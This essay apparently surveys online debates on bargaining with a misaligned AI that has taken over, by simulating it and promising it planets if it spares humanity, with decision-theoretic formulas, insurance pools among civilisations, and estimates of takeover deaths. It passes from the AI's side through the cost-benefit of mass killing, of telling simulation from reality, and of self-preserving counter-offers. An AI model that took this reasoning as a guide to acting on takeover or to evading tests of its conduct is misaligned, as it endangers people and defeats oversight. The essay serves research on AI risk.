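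3. It does this before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether its world is a simulation.

The winners then reveal themselves and give the AI 10 real planets, which it may use as it likes as long as it does not torture sentient beings. If it harms people or starts testing first, the winners stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

The third condition matters because a real AI will not stay unsure forever about whether it is in a simulation. As it spreads through space, it will consider it less and less likely that anyone would simulate so large a world. But by then it will have rewritten its code, so it will still leave Earth alone while it takes the rest of the universe.

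Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it 2 planets if it left some people alive and free, or killed everyone but kept conscious digital copies of them running. He would give up to 10 more planets for improvements to life on Earth. The AI would have to guess these terms. Soares had argued that a bargain with a boxed AI requires people to define exactly what they want, but Matolcsi is asking for much less. An AI that learned in training which actions people reward could probably work out that they want to be left alone.

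These deductions would not prevent a violent takeover. The AI might lose one or two planets for killing a billion people. If the killings also raised its chance of winning a universe of 10²² stars by one in a trillion, it would gain ten billion stars on average. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might bomb the United States if this helped it win, although it would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea.

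### The price of sparing Earth

Let w be the weight of the branches where humanity wins, and R the number of planets people pay in each of them. Let c be what it costs the AI to spare Earth in a branch where it wins, also measured in planets. The AI can't tell whether it is real, so it makes the same choice in both cases. If it values every planet equally, whichever branch the planet is in, a policy of sparing Earth gains it wR and costs it (1 − w)c. It therefore spares Earth if:

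wR > (1 − w)c

If w is 0.1 and c is one planet, 0.1R must be more than 0.9, so R must be more than 9. The price rises quickly as human victory becomes less likely:

| Weight of the branches where humanity wins | Planets that each must pay to save one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 1 |
| 0.1 | More than 9 |
| 0.01 | More than 99 |
| 0.001 | More than 999 |

The formula doesn't include the number of simulations. Suppose w is still 0.1, and people run 90 simulations in each branch they win. The simulated AIs have a combined weight of 0.1 × 90 = 9, and the real ones have a weight of 0.9. An AI that cannot tell which it is should assign a probability of 9/9.9, or about 0.91, to being in a simulation. It now needs a reward of only slightly more than 0.1 planets to comply, because a 91% chance of gaining 0.1 planets balances a 9% chance of losing one planet. But the winners have to give this reward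 90 times, so the total is again 9 planets.

If they gave 10 planets to each of the 90 AIs, they would give away 900 planets, a hundred times the minimum. Matolcsi says he made up the figure of 10. Ryan Greenblatt, who agrees with most of the proposal, notes that the right reward depends on how many simulations people run.

The AI may give up much more than one planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, so keeping it habitable could cause a delay. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach forever. That is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but expanding aliens might claim some of the rest, which would make the loss a larger share of what the AI could otherwise claim. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most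 one part in a hundred million of that share from a year's delay.

If w is 0.1, the winners would have to give up nine times as much, or about one part in eleven million. Matolcsi thinks people would readily give one part in ten million, which is slightly more than enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Matolcsi is leaving out the risk to the AI. While it held back, an asteroid might destroy it or someone might build a rival.

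### Whether the simulations do any work

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that the simulations make no difference to an AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses. He imagined humanity winning in one branch in a billion and simulating the AI a trillion times in each winning branch. The AI should then think it is a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. But by the formula above, it would still require about a billion planets in return for sparing one.

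Soares at first took this as a reason for the AI to refuse, because he thought people were asking for the whole universe. When Greenblatt pointed out that they were asking for one planet, Soares withdrew that objection but not the point about numbers. Habryka agreed that simulating the AI millions of times was mostly a distraction. He thought the winners could trade with AIs in other branches in the usual acausal way, with each side predicting the other.

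This is correct for an LDT agent that values planets equally in every branch, and the winners could reward such an AI if they predict that it would spare people, without ever running it. But a CDT agent, like Nelson's rogue AI, will spare people only if it might be in one of the simulations, so the winners need to run at least one.

Matolcsi would run many simulations because the first AI to take over might not calculate expected values. It might ignore a 10% chance of being in a simulation, whatever the reward, but take a 91% chance seriously. Running the simulations should take few resources compared with the rewards, so dividing the same total reward among more AIs would add little to the resources needed. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that the winners would have to run simulations anyway to find out which AIs spare people.

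| AI that has taken over | Does accurate prediction without simulation persuade it? | Does the number of simulations matter? |
|---|---|---|
| LDT agent that values every branch | Yes | No |
| CDT agent unsure whether it is real | No | There must be at least one |
| AI that acts on whatever it thinks most likely | No | Yes, most AIs in its position must be simulated |

An AI might instead care about the experiences of its copies, counting each copy separately. Soares accepts that the number of simulations would then matter, but he considers the scheme a threat that such an AI should ignore. Matolcsi offers the server partly to avoid this, since he wants even an AI that refuses the deal to end up better off than if nobody had created it. The server meets Soares's objection if the AI wants the largest total of good experiences, because even a modest life on a server adds to that total. But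 if the AI wants a high average, many copies living on servers could lower it, and the objection stands.

Soares also argued that the winners would mostly simulate AIs that never arise in any real branch, so a real AI could be almost certain that it was not in one of their simulations. Matolcsi replied that the AI knows no better than the winners which worlds the laws of physics produce. Suppose people align AI in half of all branches and run two simulations in each. A new AI should then be two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation. Details such as its maker's name may be surprising, but equally so in a simulation and in reality.

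The two men agreed to bet $100 on the question and let judges decide. While they were drafting the terms, Soares conceded the point. He still thinks it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence about where it is.

The winners' moral limits on what they simulate could also help an AI work out whether it is real. Matolcsi wants every being they create to end up glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated people to be unconscious or controlled by actors outside the simulation. But the winners must simulate some conscious AIs, because otherwise a conscious AI would know that it was real. Similarly, an AI that found its whole existence miserable could conclude that it was real, since no decent simulator would have created it, and then kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this risk than create such an AI.

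The winners might also find some AIs' goals repugnant. If an AI's great joy was hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets with robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones. He accepts that compromise may be impossible with some AIs.

### Why the survivors would have to be updateless

Whether the bargain is worthwhile for people depends on how much they want to save Earth in the branches where they lose. Let V be the number of planets they would give up in one branch to keep people alive on Earth in another of equal weight. Before anyone knows who will win, a policy of rewarding the AI gains them (1 − w)V and loses them wR. At the smallest reward the AI will accept, wR equals (1 − w)c, so the policy is worth adopting if V is greater than c, meaning that people value Earth and its inhabitants more than the AI values what it gives up.

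Many people would meet this condition easily, but total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might not. They could fill the extra planets with happy people, and Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for them. He partly sympathizes with their view, but he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

Suppose that w is 0.1, people pay 10 planets in each branch they win, and they would give a thousand planets to save Earth. The value of paying, measured in planets, changes once they know the outcome:

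| When people decide | Value of paying | Value of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before they know who wins | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10 = 899 | 0 |
| After they have won | −10 | 0 |

The second row leaves out the losing branches because the survivors now know that they are not in one. A CDT agent refuses to pay because handing over planets cannot affect another branch. An updateful EDT agent also refuses. Under Matolcsi's scheme, the winners pay the simulated AI only after they have seen it spare people, so paying gives them no new evidence about how it behaved.

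An AI that foresees this has no reason to spare anyone. The humans initiate the trade, so they have to be updateless or find some other reason to reward the AI. As in Nelson's scheme, the AI can be a plain CDT agent, provided it expects the winners to keep their word.

Survivors might have another reason to reward the AI if they believe the losing branches really exist and care about the people there. In the quantum version of counterfactual mugging, this was enough to make an EDT agent pay, because its choice was evidence about what Omega did in the other branch. But the simulated AI's behavior gives the survivors better evidence than their own choice does. That AI could not tell whether it was simulated, so if it spared people, a real AI like it almost certainly did too.

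Let d be the amount by which deciding to give the reward raises the survivors' probability that AIs in the losing branches spare people. If the survivors care about every branch in proportion to its weight, giving the reward is worthwhile when (1 − w)dV is greater than wR. With the numbers above, d must be more than about one in 900. It could easily be that large before they run any simulations, but after they have watched many AIs, it could be close to zero.

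Such survivors should bind themselves before looking at the simulation results, for example by handing the planets to a system that gives out the rewards automatically. If they wait, they will reward the AIs only if they are still unsure about AIs they have not simulated. Concern for other branches depends on this uncertainty, which the simulations remove, so it is a weaker exception here than in counterfactual mugging.

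Greenblatt thinks advance commitments matter only for people who follow EDT and care less about other universes than about their own, and that people who cared equally about both could reward the AIs later. Waiting would work only if they decided before learning too much from the simulations. In his view, followers of updateless decision theory would make any useful commitment by default, and followers of CDT would see no point in making commitments to influence distant agents.

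A promise could also give survivors a reason to provide the reward if they value keeping their word, as the honourable AI that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss does. Matolcsi relies on this kind of reason.

### Whether anything could bind the survivors

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against promising to carry out the scheme. He thought acausal trade could be dangerous, and that people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrives. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit to the scheme, because nothing people do today would bind them in the distant future. He argued that Matolcsi's case is much weaker if the AI does not know whether the survivors will deliver the reward.

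Alexey Turchin, who wrote the letter to future AIs, answered that an AI with no idea whether the winners would keep their promise might put the chance at 50% and still accept. In the formula, a 50% chance doubles the number of planets the winners must promise, so with w at 0.1 they would have to promise more than 18 instead of 9. They could still promise that many, but if the AI thought that only one promise in a million would be kept, it would want more than nine million planets.

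Matolcsi said he wanted to commit because he expected his feelings to change. He now fears that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small part of the universe to prevent it seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a victory, he and his friends would be safe, and ten planets might seem too much to give up. By committing now, he would be yelling at his future self to save the others anyway.

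Dai could not see why the future self would keep the vow. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which the adult would just ignore. Another commenter, Ben Pace, said he knew some adults who had made such commitments to themselves, but agreed this was unusual.

Matolcsi accepted the comparison but changed the amount. He thought a child who solemnly vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of his future money on action figures would usually keep the vow as an adult. An adult with $10 million would have to spend ten cents.

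Dai replied that people today might keep such a vow because they suspect they owe something to their former selves, but he doubted that people in the far future would think so. He also argued that small sums seem trivial to the rich because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, which would not be true of future utilitarians who turned resources directly into what they valued. One hundred-millionth of the reachable universe would contain at least a hundred trillion stars, and such people would value every star equally.

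Dai's second reply is persuasive about utilitarians, but the scheme does not need everyone to contribute. Matolcsi points out that if the 8 billion people now alive each received an equal share of the universe, 80 of them could together cover a year's delay. This assumes humanity had an even chance of winning, and with w at 0.1 it would take 720. The initiator could therefore be a small group with old-fashioned loyalties, as long as the rest of humanity let them use their shares as they wished.

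Updatelessness alone might not be enough, because Matolcsi fears that his values will change as well as his knowledge. He worries that if his future self merely "thinks carefully" about the question in safety, he will decide he is a total utilitarian after all. He could then disregard the fact that humanity had won and still refuse to reward the AIs, because he would no longer want to exchange ten planets for one.

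Survivors might also find ways to satisfy the same concern with fewer resources. Habryka was unsure whether he would rather save people in other branches or recreate Earth in his own, which seemed much easier. Another commenter suggested asking the AI only to make people's deaths painless, and then simulating those people in the winning branch. Matolcsi conceded that his preference for Earth continuing in the ordinary way might be incoherent, but he still thought it deserved far more than a hundred-millionth of his resources.

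Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out that Dai's objection also applies to updateless decision theory, since a later self might see no reason to follow that either. Dai answered that if his future self followed something like it, he would do so because he thought it was right, not because of an old commitment. But Dai was puzzled that anyone who cares only about the real world would still want to bind a later self who knows more about it. DiGiovanni replied that the later self's knowledge gives him different incentives, as with Parfit's hitchhiker once she is safe in the city.

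The AI's limited foresight could also be a problem. Greenblatt points out that sparing people requires the most sacrifice from the AI during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant agents. If its conduct does not depend on whether the survivors would reward it, they have no reason to do so. He thought a well-specified binding commitment might still work, because the AI would only have to understand and believe it. Matolcsi says he wrote his essay mainly to give future AIs evidence that people would carry out a proposal like this.

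After the discussion, Matolcsi settled for a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know whether it would. He will argue for the scheme and spend a significant share of his own resources on it, provided that no serious new objection has appeared and it uses only a small fraction of the universe. He invited others who expected to own stars to promise the same.

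### Simulations run by a victorious AI

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had killed everyone and taken over the universe could also run simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. These simulations would only have to fool a young AI, and a young AI that knew about this plan would no longer assume that its simulators were human. If the AI wins much more often than people do, it would also have the resources to run many more simulations.

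In the example with 90 simulations per winning branch, human-run simulations have a total weight of 9. For a young AI to be 99% sure that it was not in one of them, AIs would need to run about 990 simulations in each branch they won.

This would work against an AI that acts on whatever it thinks most likely, but not against one that compares expected gains. If the victorious AI does nothing for its simulated copies, they gain and lose nothing by sparing people, so the young AI can ignore that possibility. It still has 9 units of weight on simulations where people will reward it and 0.9 on the real world, so it will still spare humanity for slightly more than 0.1 planets per simulation.

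Bushnaq doubted that a contest over simulations would be necessary. He thought that a good decision theory would make the AI consider only how likely people were to win and how much they would then give it. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob fighting over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, they might agree to give Bob a small share, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Humanity's share might be enough for a billion years on Earth or for only one year. Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing people.

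Matolcsi answered that running simulations would be the part of Bushnaq's plan that took few resources. To cancel the human offer, the AI would also have to reward its copies for not sparing people, and some humans would give far more than one planet to save Earth. A paperclip maximiser also has little to offer a copy of itself, because the copy would realise that any planet it was promised would become paperclips anyway.

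The victorious AI also needs a reason to run the simulations, since it has already won and they cannot change what it did when it was young. A CDT agent would therefore not run them, just as a CDT survivor would not give the promised reward. An updateless AI might, but if it compares expected gains, its younger self doesn't need help to resist large numbers of simulations. The AIs that such simulations could most easily sway are therefore unlikely to run them.

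An AI that cares mainly about its own survival is harder to make a deal with. Matolcsi originally hoped to get more from such an AI, or from one with a difficult but limited task. The winners would guarantee its survival or the completion of its task if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. They would give it a 50% chance if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it refused to cooperate. But an AI that wants to survive has a real counter-offer, because it could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and grant every copy a long and successful life.

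Matolcsi wrote that he did not know how to reason about this strategy. He later agreed that his more ambitious offer would probably fail, because other simulators could make their own offers. He still thought that an AI of this kind would spare Earth, because it would give up little by doing so and would improve its chances of a reward if its simulators are human.

### Later discussion

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak* (2025) proposes a variant in which the simulators alter what an AI believes about logic. The AI could then never rule out that it was being tested by beings who reward kindness to weaker agents, even if it seemed able to prove that humans always lose. Its author argues in a reply to Matolcsi in the comments that trade through ordinary simulations is a zero-sum game against an updateless paperclip maximiser. Any trade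 would produce more paperclips and less of whatever people value, since surviving people would need fewer resources to copy themselves than to trade for the lives of their doomed counterparts.

This objection assumes that a new copy in a winning branch is as good as a person who survives in a losing one. People who think so have a V of about one or less, so they should not adopt the policy even without this objection. The trade still benefits both sides if the humans making it want particular people to go on living where they are.

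In the same discussion, Matolcsi said he would now write many things differently but still mostly stood by his proposal. He thought the crucial question for any such scheme was how an AI could know who was simulating it and what they wanted. It might think its simulators care about octopuses, or that they are crystal people who want nobody to break rocks.

His answer, which he credited largely to a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, is to begin with the most obvious partners. The winners of the AI race, both human groups and misaligned AIs, could first trade with one another across branches that separated on the day ChatGPT came out. Their coalition could then make deals with the winners in branches that separated earlier, and eventually with stranger worlds. The values of more distant partners would be harder to guess, and Matolcsi said he had no idea how to please beings in a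 world where 2 + 2 = 5.

In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that a simulation of Earth just before people can make lasting deals would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even people who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell this information to traders. A sceptical commenter objects that nobody can be very sure acausal trade happens, because there is still no formal decision theory without serious flaws from which to derive it. Davidson replies that simulation-based trade can work even with causal decision theory (CDT), so it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow one of the familiar theories.

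The sceptic also objects that trade would be hard to enforce, because no civilisation can simulate all the others. Each would have to simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation could then benefit from the general willingness to trade without giving anything in return, and if enough of them did this, trade could collapse. Davidson replies that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each will also be simulated about a million times. He suggests that every civilisation could reward the ones it simulates only if it sees them rewarding the ones they simulate.

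If this worked, it would be another exception to the claim that the survivors must be updateless. Suppose they have won and owe an AI 10 planets, but suspect that someone is simulating them and will give them 100 planets if they hand over the 10. Even CDT agents would do so if they thought this more than 10% likely, because handing over the planets might cause the larger reward. Like the AI they are testing, the survivors would then be unsure whether they were in a simulation. Davidson leaves open whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement. Each would have to believe that its own simulators were following the same rule, and a civilisation that became certain it was real would lose this reason to hand over the planets.

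## An insurance pool among civilisations that may lose control of AI

In Matolcsi's scheme, surviving versions of humanity give resources only to AIs that spare other versions of humanity. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Ryan Greenblatt extended the idea to alien civilisations. Civilisations that keep control of their AIs would give resources to AIs that escape control elsewhere, provided those AIs leave their makers alive. Matolcsi later said that if he rewrote his essay, he would present his scheme as this kind of insurance, shared by young civilisations that do not yet know how likely they are to align AI.

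Greenblatt's example has three inhabited planets of equal weight in one universe. Each has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others. The inhabitants would all give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that the planets that keep control will pay for the rest, except for any planet that would have broken the agreement. If c is the price of saving one planet, the possible results are these:

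| Planets that keep control | Probability | Each survivor pays | Planets saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | Nothing | None needs saving |
| 2 | 3/8 | c/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2c | 2 |
| 0 | 1/8 | Nobody can pay | 0 |

Joining cuts each planet's risk of extinction from 50% to 12.5%, and each planet gives up 0.375c on average. No planet gives up more than 2c, so all three should join if c is less than one two-thousandth of a planet's future resources.

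### Paying the premium after the danger has passed

People buy ordinary insurance before they know who will fall ill, and courts enforce the contract. The civilisations in this pool have signed no contract, and many of them could never meet. By the time a civilisation owes its premium, it knows it has kept control of its AI. It is then in the same position as Matolcsi's survivors, so it has to be updateless or have some other reason to contribute, such as concern for the civilisations that lost control.

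Soares objected that competent civilisations could find out that they were safe before joining. He compared the pool to cancer insurance, which nobody would share with a lifelong smoker who has a grapefruit-sized throat tumour. The smoker could plead that everyone would have joined before checking for tumours, but the others would answer that they don't smoke, and he would have to rely on charity.

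Greenblatt replied that this was counterfactual mugging again, with something like the 20th digit of pi in place of the coin. Suppose each planet could think for a while and learn whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Before finding out, the planets would all prefer a deal that stayed in force whatever they learned. Likewise, the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking.

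Joining the pool requires more than ignoring a coin toss, because how hard it is to align AI is partly a logical fact, which a good enough reasoner could discover just by thinking. Soares treats such an offer as a reward for making a decision that does not depend on some fact, and would accept if the reward were worth more than using the fact. A late digit of pi has few other uses, but a civilisation's competence is hard to separate from its ability to reason at all, so he likens the pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print.

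Another commenter answered that a successful civilisation's aligned AI would decide whether to contribute to the pool. That AI could reason well regardless of how competent its makers were, so it could disregard what it knew about their competence as easily as it could disregard a known digit of pi. This answers Soares's point about reasoning ability, but the AI would still have to be updateless about logical facts, and there is no agreed theory of how to do that.

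Soares does not reject updateless choice. He said he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without any earlier commitment, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines dying in the desert. He also expects some competent civilisations to look for points where their history could have gone wrong and to insure the branches where it did. But he thinks they would have better uses for their insurance budget than insuring strangers. For example, if a few rogues had nearly launched an AI too early, their civilisation could work out what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer.

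Matolcsi also proposes that members insure each other against living in a small universe. Those that turned out to live in large ones would pay on behalf of the rest. A civilisation that discovered no universe was larger than its own would have nothing more to gain, so it too would have to pay as if it had not found out.

### Failures that happen together

The pool depends on its members not all failing at once. If alignment is either easy for all three planets or too hard for all three, each still has a 50% chance of losing control, but the pool saves nobody. Soares thought this correlation quite likely. A much wiser civilisation might be able to solve alignment even if it is far too hard for Earth and any others that would want this insurance.

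Greenblatt thought the pool could work even if civilisations' outcomes were strongly correlated. He asked Soares to imagine all the civilisations that seem about as competent as ours. Even in the worst tenth of cases, he expected more than 0.1% of them to keep control, so each one that did would have to cover fewer than a thousand others. His own guess was that about 30% would keep control in those cases.

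Soares's argument about quantum branches is an extreme case of correlated failure. Suppose humanity has lost, and that winning would have taken 75 coincidences, each with an even chance of happening. The surviving branches then have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the lost ones, or about one part in 3.8 × 10²². Under the exchange formula in Matolcsi's scheme, an AI that values all matter equally would want 3.8 × 10²² stars in return for giving up one. The reachable universe has roughly that many stars, so the survivors would have to give up all of them to secure one star for humanity in the lost branches.

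The surviving share could be this small even if people today have good reason for hope. Suppose you think ordinary efforts to align AI are equally likely to be enough or to fall far short. Then either nearly all branches from here succeed or nearly all fail, and you don't know which. Soares compares this to the speed of light. There is probably more than a one in a billion chance that something can exceed it, but that doesn't mean one photon in every billion does.

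Matolcsi found a share as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe when quantum events have years to affect the outcome. In that time, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or El Salvador might allow experiments with designer babies that turn out to work. He also thought so small a share was hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Quantum events affect which children people conceive, so they helped determine whether Soares was born. If all the quantum events of the last 50 years could change humanity's chances by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work could not change them by more than that, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

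Greenblatt put numbers on this argument by supposing that Soares was 35 and that a takeover would be one in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never existed. A single quantum coin toss 35 years ago might have decided whether someone like him was born, so one toss could change the risk by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over ten years, a change in the weather might spare him an illness and give him an extra week to work. By the same estimate, that week would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion, still billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

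Soares replied that even in a fully deterministic universe, nobody should give up while they don't know the outcome. He works for the sake of the possible worlds where his choices matter. He had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which a universe trades for one star, not as an estimate of humanity's position. He guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75 changed coincidences, but he was not sure.

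Greenblatt admitted that his argument averages over how hard the problem might be, which limits what it can prove. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the outcome is finely balanced, working on AI safety could be worthwhile even if the survivors' share were almost zero in the other nine cases. The argument makes a tiny average share implausible, but people need rescuing mainly in the cases where the share is below average.

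The AI may still go by the average. The commenter who discussed aligned AIs argued that updateless traders would use the odds from before anyone knew how hard alignment was, which for Soares are something like 15% rather than 2⁻⁷⁵. An AI that had not worked out how hard alignment was would use such odds anyway. One that had worked it out would have to be updateless itself to use them, whereas the AI in Matolcsi's scheme could be a plain CDT agent. If nothing that took fewer resources saved humanity from a misaligned AI, the commenter gave insurance about a 30% chance of doing so to a substantial extent.

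### Which branches would pay

Branches that separated from ours in the last few years contain nearly the same people. The survivors there would remember how close they came to dying and would want to help the versions of themselves that did die. But if humanity is already doomed, almost none of these branches survive. Branches that separated 50 years ago had time to produce different people, so more of them may survive, but their inhabitants have less connection with us and many more lost populations to save. The broadest group of possible rescuers is all evolved life, which has every failed civilisation to choose from.

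Greenblatt thought a separation of 35 years might be recent enough. Many people alive today are over 50, so they exist in both histories, and they would probably care about their other selves and their children at least a tenth as much as if the histories had only just separated. Matolcsi added that the ratio of lost to surviving branches matters, rather than the number of lost branches, because going further back adds both kinds.

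The survivors would also have to know whom to save. Soares argued that they could easily imagine plausible civilisations but would struggle to pick out those that had really existed. He compared this to a gas that has spread through a box after starting in one corner. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of its particles now, but almost none of the arrangements described would really have developed from the corner. He guessed that even after devoting great resources to the problem, distant relatives of humanity would be left with at least 2⁵⁰ possibilities for each real case. If only one in a billion of their branches survived (about 2⁻³⁰), their offer would be diluted to about 2⁻⁸⁰, too little to trade for a star.

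One commenter thought such errors would cancel out, because a survivor who tries to help one civilisation and models it wrongly has modelled some other civilisation correctly, and other survivors will make the opposite mistake. Soares disagreed at first, but gave up his argument in the private discussion about his bet with Matolcsi. He conceded that survivors needn't guess, because they could watch for living civilisations near them that were about to release a misaligned AI and use those as their sample. He also conceded that even if the survivors guessed badly, AIs that could not tell simulation from reality should accept the offers, because together they would then control more of the multiverse.

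### Selling stored minds to nearby aliens

Soares argued that the whole arrangement reduces to a simpler one. If survivors are watching real planets, they gain nothing by hiding from the AI. In the original arrangement, they secretly wait to pay the AI two stars for giving its makers one. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers the other. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to store copies of its makers' minds.

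This is ordinary trade, because the aliens get the minds when they pay. A CDT agent could take either side, so neither has to be updateless. But the people sold would have no say in what happened to them. Soares expects their future to be strange and not necessarily pleasant, because some aliens would buy human minds for their own purposes.

He also thinks that kindness would motivate the friendly buyers more than any contract. People who say they would rescue aliens whose AIs had killed them don't usually add the condition an insurance pool would need, that the aliens would have done the same for us. But he conceded that aliens acting out of contractual obligation might be more than a negligible share of the buyers.

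Matolcsi called the private discussion much more productive than their public exchange. He would still run some simulations to protect people whose AI eventually learns that no friendly aliens are within reach. Like Habryka, Soares suggested that distant survivors might prefer to simulate the dead at home, so that they wouldn't have to compensate an AI.

Either way, Soares thinks it is fair to say that the AI kills everyone. In his view, always mentioning that aliens might buy the stored minds would be like telling people to wear seat belts and adding that death may be impossible.

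The pool would also face competing bids. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its last planet into staples. If that AI's branch had more weight than the human survivors' branches, its offer might be worth more. Matolcsi's answer to Bushnaq applies here too, since an AI that values every planet equally would find it hard to outbid people who care about Earth. This seems right unless the rival has a special interest in Earth. Greenblatt noted that buyers of stored minds need not compete, because the AI can copy the minds.

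They also disagreed about how large the pool would be. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life ends up with about 1% of everything and would spend a millionth of that on saving aliens, or one part in a hundred million of the total. Soares was willing to assume the 1% for evolved life in general, but doubted that humanity's own branches get that much or that anyone would spend a millionth of their share on aliens.

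### What delay adds to the premium

Sparing Earth may also delay the AI's expansion, which would raise the premium. Matolcsi takes his lower figure for the cost of a year's delay from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and his higher one allows for expanding aliens. If a share s of equally wealthy civilisations keep control, each must pay at least (1 − s)/s times the AI's loss. For a year's delay, the minimum premiums, as shares of a survivor's resources, are roughly:

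| Share that keep control | If a year costs one part in 5 billion | If a year costs one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One in a billion | 1 in 5 | Ten times all they have |

Soares's argument therefore needs far fewer coincidences when delay is taken into account. If winning had taken 33 coincidences, each with an even chance, the survivors would have too few resources to compensate the AI for a year's delay, even at the lower figure for its losses. At the higher figure, 27 coincidences would be too many. Greenblatt's one in 10 billion is much larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, but if that were the surviving share, the pool could not compensate the AI for a year's delay at either figure. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both acknowledged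 that trade would be difficult with so few survivors.

The delay might be shorter, or the AI might lose less from it. Matolcsi points out that a sensible AI would want to be sure it could control its successors before sending them to distant galaxies. It could leave people alone while it worked on this, and perhaps build its first factories on Mars. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. An AI that is impatient or racing against other AIs might lose much more by its own standards.

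### Deaths during a takeover

Greenblatt later estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. Several small motives might lead an AI to spare people, including payment from other branches or from aliens, and its own concern for people. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that such motives exist and are strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. One reader who replied was much less hopeful, and gave trade with human survivors in other branches about a 1% chance of providing a motive and trade with aliens a 5–10% chance.

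Another reader, replying to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that caring slightly about people does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 does not fill 1% of the pantry with apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, and an AI might always prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt answered that he meant the kind of concern that would lead an AI to give up those resources. The objection is serious for hopes that rest on an AI's kindness, but it does not apply to the pool, which would compensate a paperclip maximiser with paperclips.

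However, as in Matolcsi's scheme, enough compensation to make an AI accept a delay is far too little to make it avoid mass killing during a takeover. If avoiding mass killing lowered its chance of taking over by one percentage point, it would want more than 1% of a universe in return. If a tenth of civilisations kept control, each survivor would have to give up 9% of everything it had, compared with less than one part in ten million for a year's delay. If expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way, to kill about a quarter of humanity.

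Greenblatt's readers disagreed about how often killing people would help an AI. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that it could remove these dangers with an engineered virus once robots could keep its machines running. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could gain power gradually without provoking a stronger response and might need human allies for a time. But he thought it more likely that at least one AI would benefit from mass killing if there were many rogue AIs in different situations.

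Even after a takeover, an AI might try to earn its reward with as few resources as possible. It could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people only as software perhaps a trillionth. He counts scanning people against their will as killing them if they would still object after thinking it over. A pool that wanted people to keep living on Earth would therefore have to give the AI nothing for people kept only as software, or much less than for living people.

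## Distant AIs that bargain with a causal decision theorist

In the insurance pool, surviving civilisations reward distant AIs for sparing their makers. A civilisation with other aims, or a misaligned AI that has taken over its own universe, could make similar offers to get something for itself. Either would then be the initiator, and the responder might be a person, an AI or a prediction system on Earth.

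CDT agents do not try to influence anyone they cannot affect, but such offers can still sway them because simulations can change what they expect their acts to cause, as in Nelson's and Matolcsi's schemes. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth 2025) therefore called it "an enormous misconception" that CDT agents don't make acausal trades. Cole Wyeth replied that suspecting you are in a simulation is not the same as trading. The commenter answered that this is the only kind of acausal trade open to CDT agents, since a distant party can change their incentives only by simulating them.

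Suppose an AI controls 1,000 planets and values every planet equally, wherever it is. A distant civilisation wants the AI to hand them to a successor that shares the civilisation's goals. It runs 10 simulations of the AI, and gives some of its own planets to each copy that hands over control. If the two universes have equal weight, the AI is 10 times as likely to be simulated as real. It will hand over its planets if 10 times the reward is more than 1,000 planets. But it may give the civilisation's universe too much weight:

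| Weight the AI gives the civilisation's universe | Probability that it is simulated | Reward each copy needs | Total for 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
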